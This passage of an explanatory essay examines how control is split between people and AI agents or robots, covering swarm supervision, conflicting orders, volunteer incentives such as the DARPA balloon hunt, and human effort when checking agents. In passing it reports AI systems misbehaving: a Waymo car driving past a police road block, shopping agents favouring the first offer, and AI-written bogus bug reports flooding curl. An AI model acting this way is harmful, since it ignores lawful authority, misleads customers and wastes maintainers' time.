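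The result seems to contradict the fan-out estimate, which would allow each robot to need attention only 1% of the time. This is probably because the commander gave orders to groups. If 100 robots work in five groups and each group sorts out its own routes, the person has five things to attend to. The relevant neglect time is then the group's, which may be long even if individual robots often fail, provided others can replace them.

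The phrase "one person" can also be misleading. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided its human work into five roles over five large field experiments. The swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan but did not command the swarm directly. A swarm operator reported to the commander and recommended tactics. The other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff. A comparison of a large robot team with a conventional one should count all of these people.

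The OFFSET study covered a single commander, so it shows that such supervision is possible but not that most people could do it. The frequent overload is also a concern, because a person already at their limit has no attention left for a sudden surge in workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how changes in the size of a swarm affect its operator.

### Plans that people can refuse

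Human responders can refuse orders that would work well for a group of robots. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Human-agent collaboration for disaster response*, using AtomicOrchid, a game played outdoors with mobile phones. Players act as responders with different skills and have to team up to carry out rescues while a simulated radioactive cloud spreads. A planning agent worked out who should go where and with whom.

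The players could turn down an assignment, in which case the agent made a new plan. Human commanders adapted to the agent by taking on a more supervisory role. Teams that could request plans from the agent completed more tasks, and more efficiently, than teams in which people made all the assignments. The researchers warned that this flexibility could lead to poor performance if left unchecked. One refusal can undo several assignments, because the refuser's partner then needs someone else. Players in a game face no real danger, so they may accept or refuse assignments for different reasons from responders at a disaster.

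In HAC-ER, a disaster-response prototype that Ramchurn and colleagues presented in 2015, members of a crowd helped software interpret reports from the public. The results informed teams of people and agents who directed drones and planned the work of responders on the ground. The system also recorded where each piece of information came from, so that people could trace a decision back to the report behind it. Emergency responders helped validate the prototype, which is useful evidence that the parts work together, but not that the whole system rescues people faster than existing methods.

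### When people give conflicting orders

In both systems an agent helps people to coordinate, but people can also give an agent conflicting orders. Suppose a medic tells a drone to hover where it can relay radio messages from a clinic, and an engineer then tells it to photograph a cracked wall two streets away. Each order is reasonable given what that person knows. If the drone obeys the latest one, the medic may learn of the change only when the radio goes silent.

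There are three obvious ways to settle this.

| Rule | What happens to the drone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rank | It obeys whichever of the two is more senior | The senior person may know less about the consequences |
| Local authority by task | It obeys the medic about communications and the engineer about inspections | The two tasks may need the same drone |
| Negotiated plan | It tells both people about the conflict and proposes an alternative, such as sending a second drone | Agreement takes time |

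The best rule depends on how urgent the decision is. Suppose that the team loses 10 points if it loses the relay and 8 if it loses the photograph, and that the two people need four minutes to arrange a second drone. If each minute of delay to the photograph loses 1 point, negotiating loses 4 points and is the best choice. If the wall is close to collapse and each minute of delay loses 3 points, negotiating loses 12, and following either order immediately would be better.

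Negotiation also gets harder as the group grows. If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed plan, three people will all accept it 73% of the time, and ten people only 35% of the time. Jennings and colleagues add that several people or agents may draw up plans at the same time, and that some of those plans will not be carried out, so responders may be negotiating over proposals that already conflict.

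Fixed rank avoids the delay but needs a hierarchy that everyone recognises. That is realistic within a fire brigade, but much less so between a medic from one charity and an engineer from another. Local authority needs no common boss and leaves decisions to the people who know most about them, but somebody still has to control the resources that tasks share, including the drone's time and battery.

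A sensible team would probably negotiate the plan and its priorities before setting out, then leave each person in charge of their own part and use rank only to settle conflicts that cannot wait. The agent would also have to check each new order against its existing commitments before acting, and tell the people whose plans the order would disrupt.

A simple rule that lets anyone stop the agent but only certain people start it is safe only where stopping is safe. Stopping is safe for a drone close to a wall, but at a busy junction it may cause harm, as Waymo's cars demonstrated.

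Advice for teams with language-model agents offers little on this so far. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 guidelines based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 papers. Several guidelines on coordination recommend breaking the task down together, coordinating interdependent work through shared initiative, keeping the agent's actions visible to the team, and correcting agents that stray from the team's goals. Workshop participants thought a person should have overall control even though control shifts at particular moments.

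None of the 24 guideline titles addresses which person an agent should obey when two people give it incompatible orders, although one calls for support in managing relations within the team. The guidelines give a "team designer" the job of structuring the team, and that structure seems the natural place to record who may overrule whom. Yurrita and colleagues observe that current language-model systems rely on predefined workflows and static roles, which would make that record hard to change during a task.

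Ten more experts tested the guidelines by judging their clarity and relevance, so nobody yet knows whether teams that follow them work better. The experts found the guidelines more relevant to coding and legal work than to a travel assistant. One expert asked, "Who is the team here?", unsure whether it meant the customer or the company's staff. An agent with more than one kind of user needs to know who is on the team before it can decide whose instructions to follow.

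Sometimes the person with authority over an agent isn't its user. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that met a rolling road block, where a police car weaves across every lane of a motorway to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo car tried to drive past. In November 2026, the company recalled its cars to change how they handle closed motorway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The police already had authority over the car, but they couldn't exercise it because the car's software didn't recognise their order.

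San Francisco's officials had a similar difficulty on the night of the power failure. They could see which cars were in the way, but they could not move the fleet directly and struggled to reach the company, which in one case took almost an hour to respond. The city now expects Waymo to comply with emergency geofences, boundaries that emergency services can set around a scene to keep driverless cars out. With a geofence, local officials can give every car at once an instruction that its software can follow, without adding to the helpers' queue.

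## How does the need to attract participants limit who can lead?

A driverless car can't go home when it receives an instruction it dislikes, but a volunteer can. Where people are free to leave, a team can use a particular division of control only if everyone it needs would rather take part on those terms than stay out. Economists call this a participation constraint. For each person the team needs,

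pay + reputation + enjoyment − effort − dislike of the terms ≥ value of their best alternative

An agent's "order" to a volunteer is therefore an offer, which the volunteer will compare with whatever else they could do. Suppose a resident in the disaster area values an afternoon of clearing rubble on their own street at 5, the same work across town at 2, and staying at home at 3. If planning software is equally likely to send them to either place, the work is worth 3.5 to them on average, so they sign up. If it then sends them across town, they go home, because 3 is better than 2. To keep them, the software has to assign work that is at least as good for them as leaving every time they can leave, not just on average at the start.

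The coordinators could send paid staff across town and let residents choose their own streets. They could also add a reward worth more than 1 to the distant job. Jennings and colleagues suggest double pay or community service awards for people who take on urgent tasks outside their own area.

They distinguish money from reputation and from intrinsic motives, such as interest in a cause or enjoyment of a hobby. Their example of reputation is the website Avvo, where American lawyers answer strangers' questions for free and receive a public ranking, which may bring them paying clients. People who work out of interest are cheap to attract but probably the hardest to direct. Volunteers who help scientists classify images on the website Zooniverse often choose the tasks they most enjoy over the ones a project most needs.

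### Ten red balloons

The best-known success in recruiting strangers quickly used money. On 5 December 2009, DARPA moored ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places around the continental United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to locate all ten. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) heard about the contest only a few days beforehand and won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

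Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, describe how the team divided the prize. It allotted $4,000 to each balloon and promised $2,000 to the finder, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to the person who had recruited the recruiter, and so on. For a chain of *n* people, the total is

$4,000 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

The total is always less than $4,000, however long the chain. A chain of four people would receive $3,750, and the team gave the remainder to charity.

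Offering the finder the whole $4,000 would have given people a reason to keep quiet, since every new recruit would be a rival for the reward. It would also have offered nothing to people abroad, who couldn't see a balloon but might know someone who could. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang, Cebrian and colleagues, 2011) reports that about a third of the tweets that spread the team's appeal came from outside the United States. The finder's share was $2,000 however long the chain was, so nobody gained by ignoring a friend's invitation and signing up directly.

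However, people could gain by inventing a recruit. Suppose Alice recruits Bob, who recruits Carol, who recruits Dave, and Dave finds a balloon. He could invite a fictitious "Dan" and report the balloon under that name.

| Who receives the money | Dave reports honestly | Dave reports as "Dan" |
|---|---|---|
| Dave, under both names | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Carol | $1,000 | $500 |
| Bob | $500 | $250 |
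| Alice | $250 | $125 |
| Charity | $250 | $125 |

The team spends no more than it promised, but Carol gets only half her reward for a real introduction. If she expects this, she has less reason to recruit anyone. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case in their data, perhaps because the contest was too short for people to notice the opportunity. Participants did exploit a later contest, a search for "knights" hidden around England. Madnick (2022), in *Bursting a Few Balloons Regarding the Famous DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, describes a man who found a knight and had his wife join his team to report it, so that both received a reward.

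### How much did the payments achieve?

The MIT team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. Each member brought in 0.8 others on average, compared with 0.26 in an earlier scheme that rewarded people for recommending a newsletter. When the average is below 1, a chain of invitations eventually dies out, so the team also needed many starting points. Its members formed 845 separate trees of recruits, which averaged about five people each, though the largest had 602.

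A team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute promised to give all the prize money to charity. It started recruiting three weeks before the contest, attracted about 1,400 people, and found nine of the ten balloons. The comparison with this team favours paying participants, but the teams also differed in their publicity and social connections, and the charitable appeal was hardly a failure.

A third team recruited observers in advance from several universities, but only a handful were active on the day, and those observers found only one balloon. The team found most of its six balloons by searching public posts and rival teams' websites. Signing up suggests that someone liked the offer at the time, but they may not be willing to drive around looking for a balloon on a Saturday.

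Madnick doubts that the payments made people search. DARPA had put the balloons in busy public places, each with an attendant who handed out certificates giving the exact location. Some finders joined the MIT team almost immediately before reporting a balloon, so they may have come across it by chance and then looked for a team that would pay them. Nobody interviewed the finders to check. If they did find the balloons by chance, the scheme would be a weaker model for finding a missing child, whose location no attendant would certify. It would still illustrate the participation constraint, because a single balloon was worthless to its finder without a team, and the finder could choose between teams.

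Also, the team could pay only if it won, so a finder who gave it a 30% chance of winning should have valued the promised $2,000 at $600. Each new recruit made winning more likely, which made the offer more attractive to the next person. A smaller team making the same promise might have struggled to attract anyone.

### Paying people to check each other

The open invitation also brought in a lot of false reports. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012) counts 124 false reports out of 186. Tang and colleagues put the total at more than 200 reports, with only 30 to 40 accurate, while Pickard told MIT News that about half were inaccurate. Some of the false reports came from members of rival teams, who later said they had enjoyed sending them. The payment scheme couldn't deter these people because they weren't trying to get paid by MIT.

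The team had to sort the reports by hand. Several people describing the same real balloon tended to word its location differently, while invented reports often repeated the same wording. One report of a balloon in Florida came from an internet address near Los Angeles. Faked photographs usually lacked the DARPA banner and attendant, which DARPA hadn't mentioned beforehand.

Naroditskiy and colleagues calculated what would get recruiters to do this checking. In their model, a recruiter can check a recruit's report at a cost *c*, and pays a penalty for passing on a false one. If *q* is the probability that a report is true, checking is worthwhile when the penalty is at least *c* ÷ (1 − *q*). But the recruiter can also refuse to take part. Under the MIT scheme, the recruiter receives a quarter of the full reward, so the full reward must be at least *c* ÷ (*q* × ¼) to make taking part worthwhile.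 The table applies both formulas to a check that costs $10.

| Share of reports that are true | Smallest penalty that makes people check | Smallest reward that makes people take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $11 | $400 |
| 1 in 3, as in the count of 186 | $15 | $120 |
| 9 in 10 | $100 | $44 |

When most reports are false, recruiters do a lot of unrewarded checking before they find a true one, so the reward has to be larger. The penalty for skipping the check has to be severe when almost every report is true, because a recruiter who skips it will rarely be caught.

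The model also supports halving the reward at each step. If everyone passes a fraction *b* of what they receive to their own recruiter, the finder's recruiter keeps *b* × (1 − *b*) of the reward, which is largest when *b* is one half. Naroditskiy and colleagues proved that no other split, even one that varies along the chain, secures everyone's participation for a smaller reward.

The proof covers only honest mistakes, because the model treats false reports as random and assumes that a check always gives the right answer. The model also assumes that the organiser can collect penalties. Nobody pays one in theory, since everybody checks, but a volunteer who sees a $100 penalty in the rules may decide not to join.

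### The defibrillators of Philadelphia

In early 2012, the University of Pennsylvania ran the MyHeartMap Challenge, in which people photographed public defibrillators in Philadelphia so that bystanders could find one when somebody's heart stopped. Jennings and colleagues report that the challenge used essentially the same incentive scheme as the balloon hunt but drew very few volunteers. They contrast the balloon hunt's financial incentives with the challenge's appeal, which was mostly to altruism.

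This recruitment problem was one team's, and the contest as a whole did not fail. Masdar Institute's *International Crowdsourcing Experts Team up to Accelerate Response to Cardiac Arrest* (2012) announced that several researchers, including Jennings and two veterans of the balloon contest, were entering as a team and would split any prize money between the people who found defibrillators and the people who recruited them. The contest attracted more than 300 individuals and teams, who sent in over 1,400 entries. According to Penn Medicine's *Two Winners Take Grand Prize*, the two winners were individuals who had each located more than 400 defibrillators.

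Teams could offer participants much less money than in the balloon hunt. The grand prize was $10,000, so a winning team with 400 defibrillators would have had $25 for each. Divided as before, this would give the finder $12.50 and the recruiter $6.25. For that $12.50, the finder had to enter a building, locate an employee who knew about the device, and get permission to photograph it. Someone willing to do this hundreds of times could work alone and keep the whole prize, whereas nobody could find ten balloons spread across a continent alone. The organisers also paid $50 directly to the first person to find each of 200 particular devices, so casual participants had another reason not to join a team.

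The volunteers' motives may have mattered too. Of 203 participants who answered questions about themselves, 71% said they wanted to contribute to an important cause, 58% mentioned fun and 43% mentioned money. But their answers don't show what would have persuaded people who didn't take part.

*Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) concludes instead from the contest that social media needs help from mass media. The balloon hunt supports this view, since visits to DARPA's website rose from about 1,000 to 20,000 a day in the final week, after a *New York Times* article. People can't accept an offer they haven't heard about, so low turnout alone is poor evidence that the offer was bad.

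Experiments that vary only the reward are more informative. In *Referral Incentives in Crowdfunding*, Naroditskiy, Stein and colleagues asked people who signed up to support a cancer charity to spread the word on social media. Naroditskiy and Tonin report that a high reward significantly increased both sharing and sign-ups, but neither a low reward nor one that also covered indirect referrals had a statistically significant effect. Cicognani describes a randomised test of reputation as an incentive in a project whose volunteers lend scientists their computers' spare power. Public badges for recruiting others increased referrals only modestly. Halving rewards along a chain of referrals is evidently not enough unless the reward is also large enough to notice.

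Recruitment can also depend on who makes the offer. After a campaign that tried to recruit people in all 50 American states, Rutherford and colleagues simulated how invitations spread between friends when some people refuse recruiters with opposing politics. The simulated campaigns reached every state less often as refusals became more common, and did better when they started in states with friendships spread widely across the country. A leader whose contacts all belong to one group, however competent, may therefore be unable to assemble a team that needs members from several.

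### When quality control drives newcomers away

Open teams need some protection against bad contributions. In another DARPA contest, to reassemble shredded documents, one team let anyone join, and attackers repeatedly destroyed its progress. Wikipedia faced a similar threat on a much larger scale, and its editors came to rely partly on software. Some programs undo suspected vandalism automatically, while others show suspicious edits to a person, who can reject them with a click.

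The number of active editors on English Wikipedia began to fall in 2007, after very rapid growth. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that the changes Wikipedia made to manage this growth created a more restrictive environment for newcomers. In their account, the main quality control system and the automated tools for rejecting contributions helped reduce the share of newcomers who stayed. Wikipedia's written rules had also become harder to change, especially for new editors.

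Governance Across Borders' *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013) notes that, in the same research, the proportion of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because newcomers had become worse. It doesn't establish that the software drove people away, because nobody randomly assigned newcomers to have their edits rejected by a tool, by a person or not at all. Those whose edits the tools rejected may have been less committed already, and Wikipedia was changing in other ways as it grew.

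Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* describes a repeat of the analysis on 769 other wikis, which on average followed a strikingly similar pattern. The problem is therefore not unique to Wikipedia, but it could also come from something wikis share as they age, such as having fewer easy articles left to write.

The mechanism is plausible in any case, and ordinary measures of a tool's accuracy wouldn't reflect it. Suppose 1,000 people make their first edit in a month, 800 in good faith and 200 as vandals. A good-faith newcomer has a 20% chance of becoming a regular editor if their edit survives and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

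| | Lenient tool | Strict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Vandals' edits rejected | 190 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| Good-faith edits rejected | 80 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| New regular editors | 148 | 136 |

The strict tool stops eight more acts of vandalism but loses 12 more future editors, who might have removed far more than eight bad edits over the years. A sensible compromise would let the software reject only blatant vandalism from newcomers and leave doubtful edits to a person who can explain what was wrong.

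### What happens when software removes the empty pictures

Software can put volunteers off in ways other than rejection. In Snapshot Serengeti, a Zooniverse project, volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Many pictures are blank because waving grass set off the camera. Removing these seems like a suitable job for a machine, since it would leave volunteers with only the pictures that have animals to identify.

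While trying to do this, the project's staff noticed that volunteers who saw fewer blanks seemed to classify fewer pictures in total. Zooniverse's *No Animals Present* (2016) reports on an experiment by its researcher Alex Bowyer, who controlled the percentage of blank pictures each volunteer saw. Showing fewer blanks shortened people's sessions. The analysis covered 1,506 sessions, according to MICO's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti*. (MICO was a research project in which Zooniverse took part.)

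MICO's follow-up note, *Snapshot Serengeti an Unexpected Discovery*, says that the researchers could only speculate about why people did more when 80% of the pictures were blank. Seeing an animal may be more exciting after a run of blanks, or the blanks may be a quick and restful break from harder pictures.

A shorter session can still produce more useful work. Suppose that a volunteer looks at 60 pictures, of which 80% are blank, and identifies animals in the other 12. If software reduces the blanks to 40% and the volunteer stops after 30 pictures, they identify animals in 18, which is 50% more from half as many pictures. With these percentages, keeping the blanks would produce more identifications only if it made sessions more than three times as long. The researchers warn against wasting volunteers' time, and say that inserting known blanks is justified only if it gains more classifications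 than it uses up.

The same comparison applies whenever software reassigns work. If a new allocation makes each hour of work more valuable by a fraction *g*, the team gains only if it keeps more than 1 ÷ (1 + *g*) of its members' hours. For example, an allocation that improves each hour's work by 20% has to keep more than about 83% of the hours. Deferral is particularly at risk of losing too many hours, because it may produce the most accurate decisions on the first day but also create a queue of hard cases that fewer volunteers open each week.

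### Drivers who turn down the algorithm

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft give software an unusual degree of control, since it matches each passenger with a driver and sets the fare. But drivers can decline a trip, switch to a rival company or stop for the day.

Suppose a driver can usually earn $24 an hour. The software offers a ten-minute trip that pays $8, but the passenger is 12 minutes away. The driver would give up $8.80 of other earnings to take it, so they should refuse, even if they are the nearest driver and sending them would be best for the passenger. If the passenger were four minutes away, the driver would give up only $5.60 and should accept.

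Companies have tried to limit refusals by hiding the destination until the driver accepts, or by withholding benefits from drivers who decline too often. These measures may persuade a driver to accept a particular trip, but they also make the work less attractive, and drivers who can't turn down bad trips may not log on at all.

Drivers can also manipulate the software by logging off together. In 2019, drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps at the same time shortly before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back on. The episode shows that an algorithm with complete control over prices can still depend on people who decide when they are available, though it doesn't show how common such tactics are.

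### Open-source projects and cheap contributions

Open-source software projects let outsiders propose changes to their published code, and maintainers, many of them unpaid, review the proposals. Coding agents have reduced the effort of writing a proposal far more than the effort of reviewing one. As a result, maintainers are increasingly the ones who need persuading to take part.

Suppose that an accepted proposal saves a maintainer 40 minutes of work, and every proposal takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing is worthwhile if at least half the proposals are good enough to accept. If only 30% are, the maintainer loses an average of eight minutes on each one, so the total loss grows with the number of proposals. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' records had asked for the code that agents wrote and knew what they wanted, but a maintainer who receives an unrequested proposal has neither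 advantage.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how bad the ratio of false to genuine reports can become. The project used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, said that more than 15% of reports had once turned out to be genuine, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025, so maintainers had to read more than 20 reports on average to find a real flaw. He blamed much of the change on worthless reports written with AI, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In the balloon hunt, money attracted enough people to make a day of sorting through false reports worthwhile, but curl's maintainers had to sort through them continually.

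Other projects have restricted who or what may contribute. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024. The project remains open to people, but the ban is hard to enforce because maintainers can't reliably tell how somebody wrote their code. It mainly stops contributors who are honest about using AI. In January 2026, the drawing-software project tldraw began automatically closing code proposals from outsiders. This is easy to enforce but also turns away capable newcomers, as Wikipedia's tools may have done.

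A narrower rule would limit how many unreviewed proposals a new contributor may have open at once. This would protect the maintainers' time whether a person or an agent wrote the proposals, and good contributors could earn a higher limit. More capable agents would reduce the number of bad proposals, but as long as people make the final decision, someone has to spend time reading even a perfect proposal.

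### Markets for agents with different owners

If nobody can give orders to every agent, another option is to let them bid for work. Jennings and colleagues cite research on an early case, in which electric vehicle owners receive incentives to charge at different times so that they don't overload the local transformer. Charging is coordinated through these incentives, and each owner keeps control of their own car.

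Suppose three charities each have a drone that could photograph a damaged wall, and the job would cost them 4, 6 and 9 in battery life and delay. Each drone's agent submits a bid. The lowest bidder gets the job but receives the second-lowest bid, so if the agents bid their true costs, the first charity receives 6 and gains 2. No charity loses by joining, because the winner never receives less than its bid. Agents also have no reason to exaggerate their costs, since a higher bid can lose them the job but can't raise their payment.

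The market selects the cheapest drone, which may not be the one best able to get a clear picture. Someone also has to define the job, judge the result and pay, which gives them a good deal of control even though they command nobody.

False identities are a more serious threat in a market for agents than they were in the balloon hunt. A person might find it tedious to invent ten recruits, but software could do it in seconds and collect $3,998 of the $4,000 for a balloon. Pickard and colleagues point out that false identities also undermine a well-known family of more elaborate auctions, and suggest certified addresses, reputation ratings or even prosecution as safeguards. A market for agents therefore has to tie each agent to an identifiable owner and attach reputation to that owner. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

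Experiments with language-model agents have exposed a different weakness. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so businesses gained far more from replying quickly than from making a better offer. Businesses can't leave a simulation, but in a real market, a business that made better offers slowly would soon have little reason to stay.

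## How does the division of control change effort and honesty?

Someone who agrees to join a team can still work carelessly or lie about how well they can do the work. Both problems depend partly on who has control. People have little reason to prepare for a decision that somebody else will probably make, and they have some reason to misstate their abilities if the team uses those statements to decide who leads.

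### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions within an organisation. A manager can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but one who knows much less than the subordinate usually accepts it for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. A programmer who approves an agent's command without reading it gives the agent real authority in the same way.

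An overloaded manager has less time to study each proposal, so more poor ones get through. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects fewer interruptions works harder to find good projects, which offsets some of this loss and can even leave the organisation better off. A software agent presumably doesn't try harder when its supervisor is busy, so this benefit would be missing.

### When a better agent makes people work less

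*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a company that employs both a person and an AI agent. The company has to choose one of several projects, some of them ruinous, and nobody knows at first which is which. The employee can study the projects to find out, and is more likely to succeed with more effort. The agent has a fixed chance of finding out and needs no motivation. The employee's favourite project is good for the company, but another may be better.

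How hard the employee works depends on what they gain by finding out:

gain if the agent decides = (1 − *E*) × *b*

gain if the person decides = (1 − *E* × *β*) × *b*

*E* is the agent's chance of finding out, *b* is what the employee's favourite project is worth to them, and *β* is the fraction of *b* they would get from the company's favourite. The employee's knowledge always matters if they have the final say, but if the agent has it, that knowledge matters only when the agent has found nothing. An employee who has the final say can still fall back on the agent's suggestion. The employee therefore works at least as hard when they decide as when the agent does, and a better agent reduces their effort either way.

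The table applies the model to invented values. The company's favourite project is worth 100 to the company and the employee's favourite is worth 90. The employee values their own favourite at 0.8 and the company's at 0.4, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort.

| Agent's chance of finding out | Value to the company if the person decides | Value if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
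| No agent | 72.0 | |
| 30% | 70.8 | 65.3 |
| 60% | 76.8 | 71.5 |
| 90% | 90.0 | 90.7 |

The 30% agent is worse than no agent at all, because it discourages more work than it replaces. The 60% agent is useful only if the person keeps the final say. With that agent, the employee's own chance of finding out is 56% if they decide and 32% if the agent does. By 90%, the agent should take over. (These figures come from the model's general equations. The working paper's shortcut for particular effort costs has the ratio of efforts upside down, and with these costs it would always give the agent control.)

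Athey and colleagues conclude that a company should sometimes choose a worse agent than it could build. If the agent is nearly perfect, the company should let it decide and keep improving it. The employee should decide if the agent is weak, the employee wants much the same as the company, and effort hardly depends on the agent's quality. Improving the agent still helps in that case. But if a better agent would make employees put in much less effort, the company may prefer a less reliable one, so that they keep looking for answers themselves. When employees have the final say, the company may even prefer an agent biased towards projects they dislike, because they will work harder to avoid accepting its suggestion.

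This is a weaker argument for bad software than it seems, because an unreliable agent in the basic model stays silent more often, while a poor agent in a real office gives wrong answers. A company could get much the same effect by having an accurate agent skip some cases, or by hiding its answer, as Agarwal and colleagues recommended for many of the X-rays that radiologists should read.

### A worked example of preparation

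In an invented example, preparing for a decision raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 90%. A right decision is worth 1 to them if their decision counts, and the effort of preparing is a loss of 0.1. Preparation is therefore worth 0.2 multiplied by the chance that their decision counts, so they prepare only if that chance reaches the threshold of one half.

Now suppose an agent is right 92% of the time, more often than the person is even with preparation. The team assigns cases at random, and the person learns which ones are theirs only when it is too late to prepare.

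| Share of cases the agent decides | Person's accuracy | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 90% | 90.8% |
| 60% | 70% | 83.2% |
| 80% | 70% | 87.6% |
| All | | 92% |

Raising the agent's share of cases from 40% to 60% increases the team's mistakes from 9.2 to 16.8 per 100 because the person stops preparing, even though the agent is the better decision-maker. If the person knew in advance which cases were theirs, they would prepare for all of them, and the team would make 8.8 mistakes per 100 at the 60% share. Telling people early would solve the problem with much less loss than weakening the agent.

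The same reasoning applies when a person checks an agent's suggestions. Suppose preparing lets them correct half of the agent's mistakes. If the agent is right 85% of the time, preparing adds 7.5 points of accuracy, less than the 10 points needed to justify the effort, so they approve everything and the pair is right 85% of the time. If the agent is right only 75% of the time, preparing adds 12.5 points, so they prepare and the pair is right 87.5% of the time.

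### The recruiters who were supposed to fall asleep

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this kind of prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so there was a right answer for every applicant. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

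Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no tool or one that was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. The results cover the 32 applications that came after 12 practice ones, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Near-perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
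| Score that also counts confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% tool were less accurate than those with the 75% tool. On right and wrong decisions alone, the difference could easily be due to chance. It comes close to the usual standard of statistical significance only in the score that also counts confidence. The difference in time spent is much clearer, but recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, so it is hard to say that the 85% tool reduced their effort. The 75% tool made recruiters spend 50% longer, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the improvement that came with it.

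The figures for the 75%-accurate tool are also odd. If recruiters followed it only about 53% of the time and still made 75.4% of their decisions correctly, they must have caught roughly 95% of its mistakes while overruling almost a third of its correct answers. People who were right 72% of the time on their own seem unlikely to have managed that, so the 53% figure may not measure what it appears to.

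Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters lowered performance, since the 85% tool would have scored about ten points higher without them. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. The company was "very pleased" with one tool and "pleased" with the other, and one had made "a few" mistakes while the other had made "some". Any of these words might have changed how people behaved. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time, and both judgments seem about right.

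Other evidence doesn't show a general loss of effort. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists took slightly longer when they could see a program's predictions. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so they seem to be shifting their effort rather than reducing it. Neither result isolates the effect of incentives, and time spent is only a rough measure of effort.

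Recent theory mostly supports the worry that people put in less effort when an AI system helps them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about a system's ability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better system produces better joint results. A worker who overestimates the system could ease off too soon. The paper also cites an analysis by Lu and Tomlin in which a prediction tool can lead managers to put less work into their own forecasts.

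### Paying people to stay alert

Paying for accuracy can give people a reason to check the agent's answers, but as with the balloon reports, the incentive has to be bigger when mistakes are rarer. If a person needs 0.1 to make up for the effort of checking an answer, and checking always catches a mistake, the payment for each right answer has to be at least 1 when the agent is right 90% of the time, and at least 100 when it is right 99.9% of the time. Almost all of this money goes to answers that would have been right without checking.

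*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that a general version of this problem arises when people label data with an AI system's help. It proposes a payment scheme with "sentinel audits" that sustains some human effort at a limited cost, however accurate the AI becomes.

For example, an employer could plant known mistakes in 5% of cases and pay people 2 for each one they catch. This averages 0.1 per case, just enough to cover the effort of checking, whether the agent's own error rate is one in ten or one in a million. The employer also has to deduct pay for rejecting correct answers, or people could earn the full amount by rejecting everything. The planted mistakes must also look like real ones.

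How an organisation rewards attention also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested incentives on 180 people who classified images with AI advice. Dynamic incentives reduced excessive reliance on the AI and improved the joint results. Static ones encouraged strategic behaviour that defeated their purpose. A hypothetical example is a fixed bonus for disagreeing with the AI, which would pay people to overrule correct answers. The experiment covered only image classification, and according to the paper, the effect may differ where the work is harder or more is at stake.

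Audits can also backfire if the auditor decides the case again. Aghion and Tirole explain that checking for known kinds of misconduct, such as embezzlement, makes people behave better. But when a manager studies the same question as a subordinate and overrules them, the subordinate's work is less likely to matter, so they put in less effort. By this reasoning, a person may reasonably see no point in preparing if another agent decides every case again, so an organisation should score some of the person's decisions afterwards and let most of them stand.

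Accountability could help by making a right decision worth more to the person who makes it. If having to explain mistakes raises that value from 1 to 1.5 in the earlier example, the person will prepare even when their decision has only a one-in-three chance of counting. The experiments on recruiters and image classification don't test this argument, though. Accountability could also backfire if people have to justify disagreeing with the agent but not agreeing with it, because that gives them a good reason to agree.

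### Claiming too much skill or too little

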